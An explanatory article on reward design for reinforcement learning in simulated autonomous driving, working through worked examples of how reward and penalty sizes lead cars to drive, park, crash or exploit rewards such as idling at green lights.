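# Reward design for reinforcement learning in driving: how simple and elaborate reward schemes shape behaviour

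## What a driving reward is and what makes one simple or elaborate

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number that scores what just happened, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that increase the total. In driving research, the program controls a car, nearly always a simulated one, and the number comes from a formula written by an engineer, called the reward function. For example, the formula might add points for progress along the route and subtract points for collisions. Training encourages only behaviour that raises the total, so if the formula has no term for red lights, the car will learn to stop at them only where running them leads to crashes.

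Engineers disagree about how much to include in the reward formula. Those who prefer a short formula usually argue that it makes the cause of bad driving easier to find. The usual argument for a longer one is that good driving has many parts, such as comfort, lane position and a sensible speed, which the car may not learn unless the formula includes them. Critics of long formulas reply that every added term brings another number to tune and another way for the car to score well while driving badly.

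### The training loop

A simulator divides a drive into short time steps, often a tenth of a second each. At every step the car receives an observation (nearby vehicles, lane lines, its own speed), and the policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, picks an action, usually some steering and acceleration. In practice the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The simulator then moves the scene forward, and the reward function returns a number. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm updates the network to make actions that led to higher total reward more likely.

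An episode is one drive, from its start to whatever ends it, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the drives the policy might produce (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*).

In a toy example, the car earns one point per metre travelled and loses ten for a collision, which also ends the episode. The drive lasts at most five steps, and a pedestrian walks into the road in the fourth.

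| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Car does not brake | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 − 10 = −7 | episode over | 1 |

Braking scores nine points more than crashing. By not slowing down, the car gains three points, but it loses ten for the crash and another two that it can no longer earn in step 5. Without the ten-point penalty, the car that hits the pedestrian would score higher, 11 to 10, because so little of the drive was left. If much more of the drive remained, the lost future reward alone would make crashing score lower than braking. Ending an episode is therefore itself a penalty, and its size depends on how much reward the car could still have collected.

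Most algorithms also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. With a factor of 0.9, the second reward counts for 90% of its value and the third for 81%. The two returns above become 8.44 and 2.03. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), one of the main experiments on simple driving rewards, uses a factor of 0.99 and training steps of a tenth of a second in the CARLA simulator. A reward ten seconds ahead then counts for about 37% of its value, and one thirty seconds ahead for about 5%. Because discounting makes the same reward worth more if it comes sooner, Jaeger and colleagues left out any separate bonus for arriving early. The same reward function can thus produce different driving under a different discount factor, step length or rule for ending the episode. Knox and colleagues treat the omission of any of these from a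 paper as a warning sign about its reward design.

### PPO and self-play

Most of the experiments on driving rewards use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The algorithm lets the current policy drive for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and raises their probability. It reuses the same recordings several times so that it needs less driving data, and a clipping rule keeps the new policy close to the one that made the recordings. Each update uses a portion of the recorded steps, called a mini-batch. In the largest CARLA run by Jaeger and colleagues, 128 simulators recorded 512 steps each, or 65,536 in all. PPO split these into four mini-batches of 16,384 and went through them three times, which makes twelve updates before the policy drove again. Mini-batch size turns out to determine which kind of reward works.

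In self-play, copies of the policy being trained also drive the other cars, so the traffic improves along with the learner. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a typical run in which one shared policy controls up to 64 cars in a scene. The cars move at random and crash often at first, but later follow smooth paths to their goals. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a simulator whose policy learned over 1.6 billion km of driving without any human examples, according to *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

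### Three test grounds

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that this kind of learning takes far more driving than anyone could safely do on real roads. The evidence therefore comes from simulators, and the three most important ones differ in what they can measure.

CARLA is a detailed 3D simulator of towns with traffic, pedestrians and staged hazards. Its main measure, the Driving Score, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that falls with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A car that finishes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8.

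Multiplying the penalties for each infraction makes scores on long routes very low. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a driver that handles 84% of hazards correctly and faces 90 of them, with each failure multiplying the score by a typical factor of 0.65. It averaged 14 infractions and a Driving Score of 0.6 out of 100. A Driving Score therefore means little without the length of the route and the number of hazards on it. CARLA replaced the repeated multiplication with 1 / (1 + the weighted sum of infractions) in its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, after finding that entrants could raise their scores by stopping early.

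nuPlan starts from recordings of real traffic in four cities and simulates scenes of 15 seconds in two dimensions. The other vehicles either replay what they did in the recording or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The benchmark's closed-loop score has two parts:

closed-loop score = (product of the safety checks) × (weighted average of driving quality)

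The checks cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. The average covers time to collision, progress along the route, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. Suppose a car makes 80% of the expected progress, fails on comfort and is perfect otherwise. Its average is (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 16, or about 81 out of 100, but its score is zero if it also causes a collision.

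Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, showed that a planner can do very well on Val14, the most widely used set of nuPlan scenes, just by following its lane and checking for collisions. A good closed-loop score there is therefore evidence that a planner can handle ordinary traffic, but only weak evidence that it can merge or negotiate with other drivers.

PufferDrive gives up detail for speed. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PufferDrive 2.0*, report training at 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor, whereas Jaeger and colleagues got 144 from CARLA after optimising it. This somewhat overstates PufferDrive's advantage, because PufferDrive counts a step for every learning car in the scene. Its speed advantage over nuPlan also depends on the measure. Distelzweig and colleagues give a step rate roughly 9,000 times higher, but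 their PufferDrive-based system was only 14.8 times faster when they ran the same 100 scenes in both simulators on one processor core.

The speed still changes what a small laboratory can try. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a run of 1.5 billion steps took about nine hours on one modest processor. As *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes, a typical PufferDrive scene lasts nine seconds and comes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, and each car's goal is the place where the real car ended up. *Pictura* (2026), which builds on PufferDrive, calls it the best public starting point for self-play in driving but notes that it lacks several of Gigaflow's features. PufferDrive 2.0 had no traffic lights, for instance, so its rewards could not penalise running a red light.

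### From one term to many

The first deep reinforcement learning system to drive a real car used a very simple reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) rewarded forward speed and ended the episode when the safety driver took over. Speed summed over equal time steps is distance, so the return measured how far the car travelled before a takeover. The small electric car drove on 250 metres of private road with no other traffic, and an episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. Driving straight at constant speed got the car 22.7 metres per takeover. After 11 training episodes, or about 15 minutes, the best learned policy drove the whole road without a takeover.

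Kendall and colleagues considered rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre but rejected the idea because, they argued, the system could then be only as good as the intuition behind the rule. They acknowledged that the reward they chose instead had drawbacks. It did not include a destination, so a car might learn to avoid difficult turns. Takeovers also became rarer as the car's driving improved, which left it less to learn from.

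Traffic made that last problem worse. A car that crashes after thirty seconds has taken about 300 actions, and a single penalty at the end doesn't identify which one was the mistake. Jaeger and colleagues recount that several groups found simple rewards were no longer enough once other vehicles were on the road. In 2020 Toromanoff and colleagues trained a policy in CARLA traffic by rewarding it at every step for being close to a desired position, heading and speed computed by hand-written rules. This worked and became the standard design for reinforcement learning in CARLA.

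Reward shaping is extra reward that hints at good behaviour to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, with two more arguable cases. The papers rewarded, among other things, staying near the lane centre, overtaking, and not changing lanes, which suggests little agreement on what good driving looks like. It is unclear whether simple rewards were really too weak, since Jaeger and colleagues later got one to work in CARLA traffic by changing the training settings.

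### Three meanings of "simple"

In the plainest sense, a simple reward is one with few terms, but the number of terms alone is a poor guide to quality. Jaeger and colleagues cite a reward by Lu and colleagues with only two terms, penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best possible policy under that reward is to park. Lu and colleagues got a moving car because they also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because a parked car gets hit in replayed traffic, which doesn't react to it.

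Other authors call a reward simple when its terms score outcomes rather than methods. Knox and colleagues state the rule as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Reaching the destination and colliding are both outcomes. Holding the centre of the lane is a method, and sometimes a bad one, for example beside a row of parked cars. Some terms, such as one for a smooth ride, fit both categories, because smoothness is a way of driving and also part of the result for the passenger.

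The remaining meaning concerns how the terms combine. In a weighted sum, points from one term can make up for losses in another. Suppose a reward gives up to one point per step for each of speed, lane position and comfort. A car parked neatly in its lane collects two of the three points at every step. If the reward instead multiplies progress by factors for lane position and comfort, the parked car gets nothing, because its progress is zero. Ending the episode after an infraction is stricter still, since no later reward can make up for it. The weakness of multiplication is that a single factor of zero removes the whole reward for that step, so Jaeger and colleagues keep factors above zero for faults that an agent cannot avoid early in training, such as jerky driving.

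Three published rewards show how much these meanings can differ. The first is the CaRL reward. The second is from Roach, a 2021 CARLA policy, and follows Toromanoff's design. The third is the one that Distelzweig and colleagues call simple in BehaviorBench, their benchmark built on PufferDrive.

| Reward | Terms | What they score | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Route progress, five soft penalties, six infractions that end the drive | Mostly outcomes, but also lane position and comfort | Multiplication and termination, with a small deduction for collisions and red lights |
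| Roach | Several, including speed, position and heading | Mostly method: closeness to what hand-written rules prescribe | Sum |
| BehaviorBench, simple version | Goal, collision, leaving the road | Outcomes | Sum, though each event also ends the drive |

Only the BehaviorBench reward is simple in the sense of having few terms. CaRL has twelve components, more than the nine active terms in the reward that Distelzweig and colleagues call complex. Jaeger and colleagues call CaRL simple because only progress earns points on CARLA and because no rule-based planner computes any part of the reward. They also hold that a reward should specify what to do, not how to do it, yet one of their penalties grows with distance from the lane centre. They kept that penalty because without it the car learned to drive but ignored the lanes.

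Roach and CaRL differ in both what their reward terms score and how those terms combine, so a gap in their results does not show which difference mattered. The same problem applies to the two BehaviorBench rewards. Both are sums, but the longer one adds terms about method and also changes the size of the penalties for crashing and leaving the road.

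## How the sizes of rewards and penalties decide whether a car drives, stops or crashes

In the toy drive above, the car that hit the pedestrian scored lower only because of the ten-point penalty. Whether a penalty is large enough depends on what else the car can earn. Multiplying every number in a reward function by ten doesn't change how drives rank, but changing a single number can make a crash score higher than a safe stop, or parking score higher than any attempt to drive.

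Knox and colleagues looked for such faults in 19 publications. They included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They studied ten of the papers in depth, mostly by writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. From this they developed eight sanity checks. Three test whether the reward ranks drives as people would, how much crash risk it makes acceptable, and whether it leaves out something that matters. The other five test for shaping, loopholes, redundant terms, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

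### Crashing halfway against staying parked

The ranking check compares a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so a reward function that gives the crash a higher return is flawed.

The reward published with the original CARLA simulator in 2017 has this flaw. At each step it adds up five changes:

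reward = 1 × progress in metres + 0.05 × change in speed (km/h) − 0.00002 × change in collision damage − 2 × change in overlap with the pavement − 2 × change in overlap with the other lane

Knox and colleagues measured damage and overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that wrecks the car after it has left its lane.

| | Progress | Speed | Damage | Other lane | Return |
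|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The main deterrent is losing the reward for the remaining 500 metres. A crash ten metres before the end therefore lowers the score by only about 12 points out of 1,003.

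Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for crashing halfway and for staying parked under nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task, collisions appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave crashing the higher return. One of the seven, for driving through a roundabout, subtracted 10 points for a collision and gave up to 5 per step, so two steps of good driving, a fifth of a second, could offset a crash. Toromanoff's reward, the model for later work in CARLA, subtracted one point for a crash and gave up to one point per step. Under it, crashing halfway scored 599 and staying parked scored 25. A drive has hundreds or thousands of steps, so its rewards can add up to far more than a penalty that looks reasonable beside the reward for a single step.

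A reward that fails this check can still train a fairly careful driver. Under the CARLA reward, arriving scores twice as much as crashing halfway, so a car that can arrive safely does best by doing so. The CaRL reward also fails the check. It gives 100 points for a full route and deducts 1 for a collision, so crashing halfway scores 49 points and staying parked scores none. Yet in tests by Jaeger and colleagues, the CaRL policy had about a seventh as many vehicle collisions as Roach, though it had also trained on 30 times as much driving. The flaw matters most when a car cannot drive safely, because setting off and crashing then scores better than staying parked.

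### The break-even crash rate

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. If p is the probability that a drive succeeds and G is the return, the two options are equally good when

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

They call this p the indifference point. Solving for the probability of a crash gives

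1 − p = (G(success) − G(idle)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The numerator is what the car gains by arriving instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it loses by crashing instead of arriving.

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions. It has three terms: −0.01 for every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arriving. Suppose that steps last 0.2 seconds, a successful trip takes 10 seconds and a crash happens after 5. The successful trip has 50 steps and scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The crash scores −0.25 − 10 = −10.25. A car that idles until a time limit of 20 seconds pays for 100 steps and scores −1. The break-even crash rate is therefore 1.5 / 10.75, or about 14%. (Knox and colleagues assumed a trip of 4 seconds and arrived at 16.5%.)

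| Collision penalty | Parked car | Success | Crash | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 (pays for 20 seconds) | 0.50 | −10.25 | about 14% |
| 10 | 0 (pays nothing) | 0.50 | −10.25 | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 0 (pays nothing) | 0.50 | −1,000.25 | about 0.05% |

The first two rows differ only in whether standing still is penalised. A time penalty makes parking less attractive, so driving remains the better choice at a higher risk. A longer time limit has the same effect. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions where obstacles blocked the view. With the other assumptions unchanged, this puts the break-even rate at about 33%, so the reward was more lenient at the more dangerous junctions.

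In the last row, the penalty is so large that the break-even crash rate is roughly the gain from arriving divided by the penalty. A break-even rate of one crash in a million trips would require a penalty of about 500,000.

The break-even rate does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because a car that can arrive without risk scores best by doing so. But the reward can still favour taking a risk to save time. Under Isele's reward, arriving one second sooner gains 0.05 points, and crashing instead of arriving loses 10.75. A car therefore scores better on average if it saves a second by accepting an extra crash risk of up to about 0.5%. Even a highly skilled car would benefit from taking a gap in traffic that saves a second and causes a crash once in 300 attempts. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the acceptable extra risk falls to about 0.005%.

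The other reward that passed the ranking check belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It charges 0.1 points per step, 0.1 for accelerating or braking, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Knox and colleagues calculated that driving breaks even with parking at one collision per 1.02 km. For Isele's reward the figure was 0.11 km. (Their appendix prints −516 as the LeTS-Drive crash return, but the formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to 1.02 km.)

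For comparison, they estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives per collision, using crash statistics for that age group and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score as well as a parked one. The comparison is rough. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, on all kinds of road, whereas Isele's car spends its whole 20-metre trip turning across a junction, where each kilometre is far more dangerous. One of the nine rewards was also designed for a racing game, so road safety is the wrong standard for it. Still, these differences would have to be enormous to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

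More recent rewards can look just as lenient. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and −15 for leaving the road. If a parked car scores zero and only these final rewards count, driving scores better on average than staying parked until the crash rate reaches 71% for crashes with vehicles or 63% for crashes with pedestrians. A car that must either leave the road or hit another vehicle scores five points better by hitting the vehicle, and leaving the road carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. The reward also has terms for speed and progress, and it may not be the only safeguard, since this is a method for safe reinforcement learning.

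### Penalties without a reason to move

LeTS-Drive gives no reward for arriving. A perfect trip scores about −31, so staying parked would score higher if waiting carried no penalty. Idling for two minutes loses 120 points, which makes driving the better choice.

The simplest reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A perfect drive and a parked car both score zero, the highest possible return. Staying parked is far easier to learn, and any attempt to drive risks a collision, so the car tends to learn to stay parked. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its own reward with fourteen others, including this one, in CARLA. All the cars used the same network design and training settings, and each result is an average over three training runs. Success means reaching the goal without a collision.

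| Reward | What it scores | Average speed (km/h) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | Collisions | 0.37 | 0% |
| TIRL-PPO | Collisions | 0.43 | 0% |
| LORD | Resemblance to a collision | 0.17 | 0% |
| LORD-Speed | Resemblance to a collision, speed | 18.9 | 67% |
| Chen-SAC | Collisions, speed, lane position, steering | 21.4 | 8% |
| ASAP-RL-PPO | Progress, overtaking, collisions, leaving the road | 1.25 | 0% |

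TIRL-SAC and TIRL-PPO use the collision-only reward with different learning algorithms, and their cars covered an average of 5 and 15 metres per episode, respectively. LORD uses a neural network that compares images with text to penalise scenes that resemble a written description of a collision. LORD-Speed adds only a reward for speed, which makes these two the cleanest comparison in the table. The car barely moved under LORD but completed two thirds of its drives under LORD-Speed.

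Chen-SAC has the opposite imbalance. It gives up to one point per step for speed and deducts ten for a collision, so ten steps at full speed offset the penalty for a crash. The car was the fastest tested, but it reached its goal without a collision only 8% of the time.

Two other results are harder to explain from the sizes of the rewards and penalties. ASAP-RL-PPO earns one point per metre and loses five for a collision, so driving six metres and then crashing would score better than parking. Yet the car hardly moved, which is also hard to reconcile with Wasif and colleagues' description of it as aggressive. The ChatScene reward, as printed, penalises acceleration and collisions, adds a constant 0.1 per step and has no term for speed or progress. One of its two versions nonetheless averaged 17.7 km/h and succeeded 73% of the time. The constant bonus may have helped, because the simulator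 ended any drive in which the car was stuck for 90 seconds, or the printed formula may be incomplete. Even when arithmetic shows which drive has the highest return, training may not find it.

A car trained only with penalties does not always stop completely. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) penalised a car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and gave it no reward for progress. With this reward alone, the car covered 71% to 78% of the distance the human driver had covered in the same scene, compared with 93% to nearly 100% for cars trained only to imitate human drivers. Moving could still help the car avoid penalties, because replayed traffic would hit a car parked in its path. In one scene, the car slowed down in a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind. Adding a small reward for progress to the paper's main system, which combined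 imitation with reinforcement learning, led to much more progress with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

The other common remedy is to penalise the car for taking time. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) applies a penalty at every step of a parking task so that the car does not stand still or spin on the spot. *CORAL* (2026), which trains a car to reach goals in city traffic, penalises idling. It adds no further penalty when a drive is ended because the car is stuck, since the idling penalty has already built up. The weight still has to be large enough. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that too small a weight on the desired speed can leave the car crawling or immobile.

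Too large a penalty for standing still can encourage a car to crash, because a crash ends the episode and stops the penalty from accumulating. In one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues analysed, a car that idled until the time limit scored −3,711, mostly for being below its desired speed, while the penalty for a collision was only 50. A car that could not drive would therefore lose far less by crashing at once than by waiting.

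### Why a large penalty can stop a beginner from learning

Setting the crash penalty to match an acceptable crash rate can prevent a car from learning to drive, because the car crashes constantly at first. If each crash carries a very large penalty, the car correctly learns that parking is better than its current driving. It then stops driving and gets no more practice. This is a local optimum, because small changes to the policy only bring back the crashes.

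*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) reports this happening in simulated merges and in turns across traffic. The penalty for a collision was 50 points, and completing the manoeuvre earned between 10 and 60, depending on how quickly the car did it. When the researchers raised the penalty to values such as 1,000, the cars became overly cautious and often did not attempt the manoeuvre. The break-even formula may explain this. A manoeuvre that takes five seconds earns about 28 points. If not attempting it scores zero, the break-even crash rate is 36% with the original penalty and just under 3% with a penalty of 1,000. A car early in training could easily have a crash rate between the two, which would make the manoeuvre worth attempting only with the original penalty.

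Jaeger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to CaRL. They advise keeping the final penalty small enough that, early in training, the car does not lose points by starting to drive. They set the penalty at one point, while the car can earn up to 100.

Large penalties also make returns harder to predict. PPO and similar algorithms train a second network, the value function, to estimate future reward. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the LeTS-Drive collision formula, which penalises a crash at the top speed of 6 metres per second by 36,500 points, while the penalty for driving too slowly is at most 4 points per step. The estimates therefore have to change sharply near a collision. To avoid this, the system learns the risk of collision separately from ordinary driving rewards and adds the two estimates, which makes the large penalty easier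 to learn from without reducing it.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* likewise warns that collision penalties can make the value function too pessimistic, and describes an implicit penalty as an alternative, in which a car that crashes only misses the reward for reaching its goal. Cars that explore enough reach some goals by accident, and training builds on those successes. The drawback is that this reward encourages practice without specifying how much risk is acceptable. If crashing and parking both score zero, the break-even formula makes setting off worthwhile at any crash rate below 100%.

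In reply to the objection that the crash penalty can change during training, Knox and colleagues propose setting the true reward first, with a penalty that reflects the risk people would accept on real roads. Training then starts with a much smaller penalty and raises it to the true value as the driving improves. Under Isele's reward, with idling penalised for 20 seconds, a beginner that crashes on half its trips scores higher by driving than by idling only if the crash penalty is below 2.25. Once it crashes on 10% of trips, the penalty can rise to about 14, and at 1% to about 149. If the penalty rises faster than the driving improves, the car goes back to standing still.

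Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule, and they leave it to future work to show that such strict rewards are practical to learn from. CORAL takes a related approach, changing its reward weights as training moves through stages. Its reward for reaching the goal also grows by 40% of its initial size at each stage, and on longer routes it grows with the route's length. If the crash penalty did not grow too, the break-even crash rate would rise during training, whereas Knox and colleagues recommend that it fall.

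They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well. The results of Lu and colleagues partly support this, although they trained on imitation and reward together rather than in sequence. When they trained on the hardest tenth of their scenes, adding imitation raised the distance covered from 71% to 88% of the human driver's. It also cut the share of all test scenes in which the car crashed or left the road from 5.6% to 2.8%.

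### What the reward leaves out

Leaving a term out of a reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Two drives that differ only in something the reward omits get the same return, however much the difference matters to people. Knox and colleagues listed what a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They judged that all ten of the rewards they studied closely lacked at least one of these, though they call this judgment highly subjective. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress.

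Rewards often leave out passenger comfort, which depends largely on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers feel it as a lurch when the driver brakes suddenly. Under Isele's reward, a smooth 10-second trip and a violent one both score 0.50. If the violent trip is a single step shorter, it scores 0.51 and becomes the better choice. Without a comfort term, any gain in a scored term, however small, outweighs any amount of discomfort. Lu and colleagues trained a car on penalties alone, with no term for swerving or abrupt acceleration, and the car did both. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre among the most common terms in CARLA research, but only four works with a jerk penalty.

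A reward can also include an event but leave out how serious it is. A flat collision penalty is the same for a gentle bump as for a crash at full speed, so a car that can no longer avoid a collision gains nothing by braking. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* makes the penalty grow with speed, so it is twice as large at 10 metres per second as at a standstill. The LeTS-Drive penalty grows much faster and is 73 times as large at 6 metres per second as at a standstill.

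When a missing term is added, its size matters too. Optimal Reward Shaping notes that parking agents often flicker between driving forward, stopping and reversing, and adds a penalty for every change between these states, which also penalises stopping and setting off again. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested the effect of a penalty's size by training cars to join a motorway with different weights on jerk, then testing each on roughly 19,000 merges. The cars drove more smoothly as the weight increased. There were no collisions at weights up to 0.00075, but above that the collision rate rose with the weight, presumably because avoiding a crash sometimes takes a sudden movement, which the penalty discouraged too strongly.

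## Rewards that guide every step, and the shortcuts they invite

A car that gets a reward only for arriving has little to learn from. Suppose a route has ten junctions and the car at first handles each one correctly half the time. It arrives on about one drive in a thousand. The other drives all score zero, whether the car failed at the first junction or the tenth.

Even when a drive ends in a reward or penalty, the learning algorithm has to work out which of several hundred actions caused it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a car steers sensibly for 28 seconds, then fails to brake and hits a pedestrian two seconds later. The simplest algorithms respond by making every action in that drive less likely, including the sensible steering. Over many drives these errors cancel out, because sensible steering comes before safe arrivals as well as crashes, while failing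 to brake comes mostly before crashes. But this can take a very large number of drives.

PPO speeds this up with its value function, a second network that estimates future reward. Once that network has learned that a pedestrian close ahead usually leads to a low return, its estimate drops when the car fails to brake, and PPO makes the action taken at that moment less likely. The network still has to learn this connection from crashes. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that learning from a reward that gives little guidance would be harder for algorithms based on Q-learning, which update each estimate from the estimate one step later, though they did not test any.

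A dense reward, which scores every step, makes the problem much easier. If the car loses points whenever it approaches a pedestrian too fast, the loss comes within a tenth of a second of the mistake. But to write such a reward, the engineer must already know how fast the car should go.

### The Roach reward in full

The usual design in CARLA comes from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*. Their system won the camera-only track of the CARLA driving challenge. An appendix by Knox and colleagues gives the reward as

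reward = speed term + 0.5 × position term + 0.5 × heading term

The speed term is 1 when the car drives at the desired speed and falls towards 0 as its speed moves away from that. The lane-position and heading terms are 0 when the car is in the middle of its lane and pointing along it, and fall to −1 as it deviates. The first version had no heading term, and the cars weaved because swinging from side to side near the lane centre earned almost as much reward as driving straight. In a later test without the heading term, the average angle between car and road was 1.39°, compared with less than 0.9° for the best cars trained with it.

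Roach uses a modified version. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, add up five terms at every step:

| Term | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − (gap between actual and desired speed, in m/s) / 6 |
| Position | −0.5 × distance from the centre of the route's lane, in metres |
| Heading | −1 × angle between the car and the lane, in radians |
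| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changed by more than 0.01 since the last step |
| Ending | −1 when an infraction ends the episode, with an extra penalty that grows with speed |

The desired speed is 6 metres per second on a clear road. When a hand-written detector finds an obstacle, the desired speed falls linearly to zero as the car gets closer. A car doing 5.7 metres per second on a clear road, 0.2 metres off centre and about 3° off course, earns 0.95 for its speed, minus 0.10 for its position and 0.05 for its heading, which gives 0.80 for that step. A car stopped at a red light, centred in its lane and on course, earns 1.

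Think2Drive, a later CARLA system, has a similar reward but also pays for distance. Its code is not public, so Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, filling in some missing details themselves:

reward = speed term + metres travelled + 2 × deviation term + 0.5 × steering term

speed term = 1 − |speed − target speed| / 7.5

target speed = 0.8 × speed limit × clip(distance − margin, 0, 12.5) / 12.5

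deviation term = −(distance from the route in metres) / 8

The distance in the third line is the distance to whatever the car must stop for, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 12.5. The margin is 8 metres for vehicles, 4 for traffic lights and 2.5 for stop signs. With a speed limit of 50 km/h and a vehicle 14.25 metres ahead, the target is half of 40 km/h, or 20 km/h. Finishing the route adds one point. Straying more than 15 metres from it subtracts one point, and colliding or running a red light or stop sign subtracts one point plus the car's speed in metres per second.

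Toromanoff and colleagues tested how much the changing target speed matters by training one car with a constant target of 40 km/h, so it had to learn braking from episode endings alone. It passed 31% of traffic lights without an infraction, which is close to chance because the lights were green a quarter of the time, and 42% of pedestrians without hitting them. Among cars trained with the changing target, the one that crossed the most junctions reached 98% for traffic lights and 82% for pedestrians.

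A simple calculation suggests why the difference was so large. Suppose a car reaches a light that will stay red for another 30 seconds, the discount factor is 0.99 and the car drives perfectly afterwards. With a constant desired speed, waiting earns nothing until the light changes and is worth about 5 points in total. Running the light loses 1 point and ends the episode, so waiting is better by about 6 points. With a desired speed of zero at red lights, waiting is worth 100 points and is better by 101, an advantage about 17 times as large. However, the constant-speed reward was a weak baseline, because it rewarded the car for approaching red lights at 40 km/h. The test does not show how a reward with no speed term would have done.

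Zhang and colleagues also write that the speed term "helps substantially" in training Roach. But a training rule separate from the reward also helped with credit assignment. When an episode ended in a collision or at a red light, the rule pushed the car's actions in the last 100 steps towards slowing down. If the car had been blocked, the rule pushed them towards accelerating.

### Waiting at a green light

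Jaeger and colleagues found that cars trained with the Roach reward sometimes learned to stop at green lights and stay there. At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises to 6 metres per second and the same car earns nothing. CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green, so the car soon earns the full reward again, and it runs no risk of a collision while it waits.

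Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30, and the car receives a reward ten times a second. The table starts when the light turns green.

| What the car does | First 10 seconds | Next 30 seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the line | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Drives on, earning 0.80 per step | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Drives on and crashes after 20 seconds | 80 | 80, minus the crash penalty | less than 160 |

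A good driver gains only 20 points by setting off, while a beginner who crashes loses at least 140. The waiting car can also collect another 300 points in the next cycle without getting any closer to its destination. Roach's training routes have no natural end either, since the car gets a new destination whenever it reaches the old one. If the reward were given only once for each part of the route, the waiting car would get nothing.

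Zhang and colleagues end episodes in which the car stays blocked, which limits how long a motionless car can collect reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, a cut-off more than a minute away makes almost no difference to the return. Waiting from the start of the green phase returns about 35 points, while driving without ever crashing and earning 0.80 per step returns 80. If the risk of a crash is the same at every step, waiting earns more than driving for any car that crashes more often than about once every eight seconds, even before counting the crash penalty.

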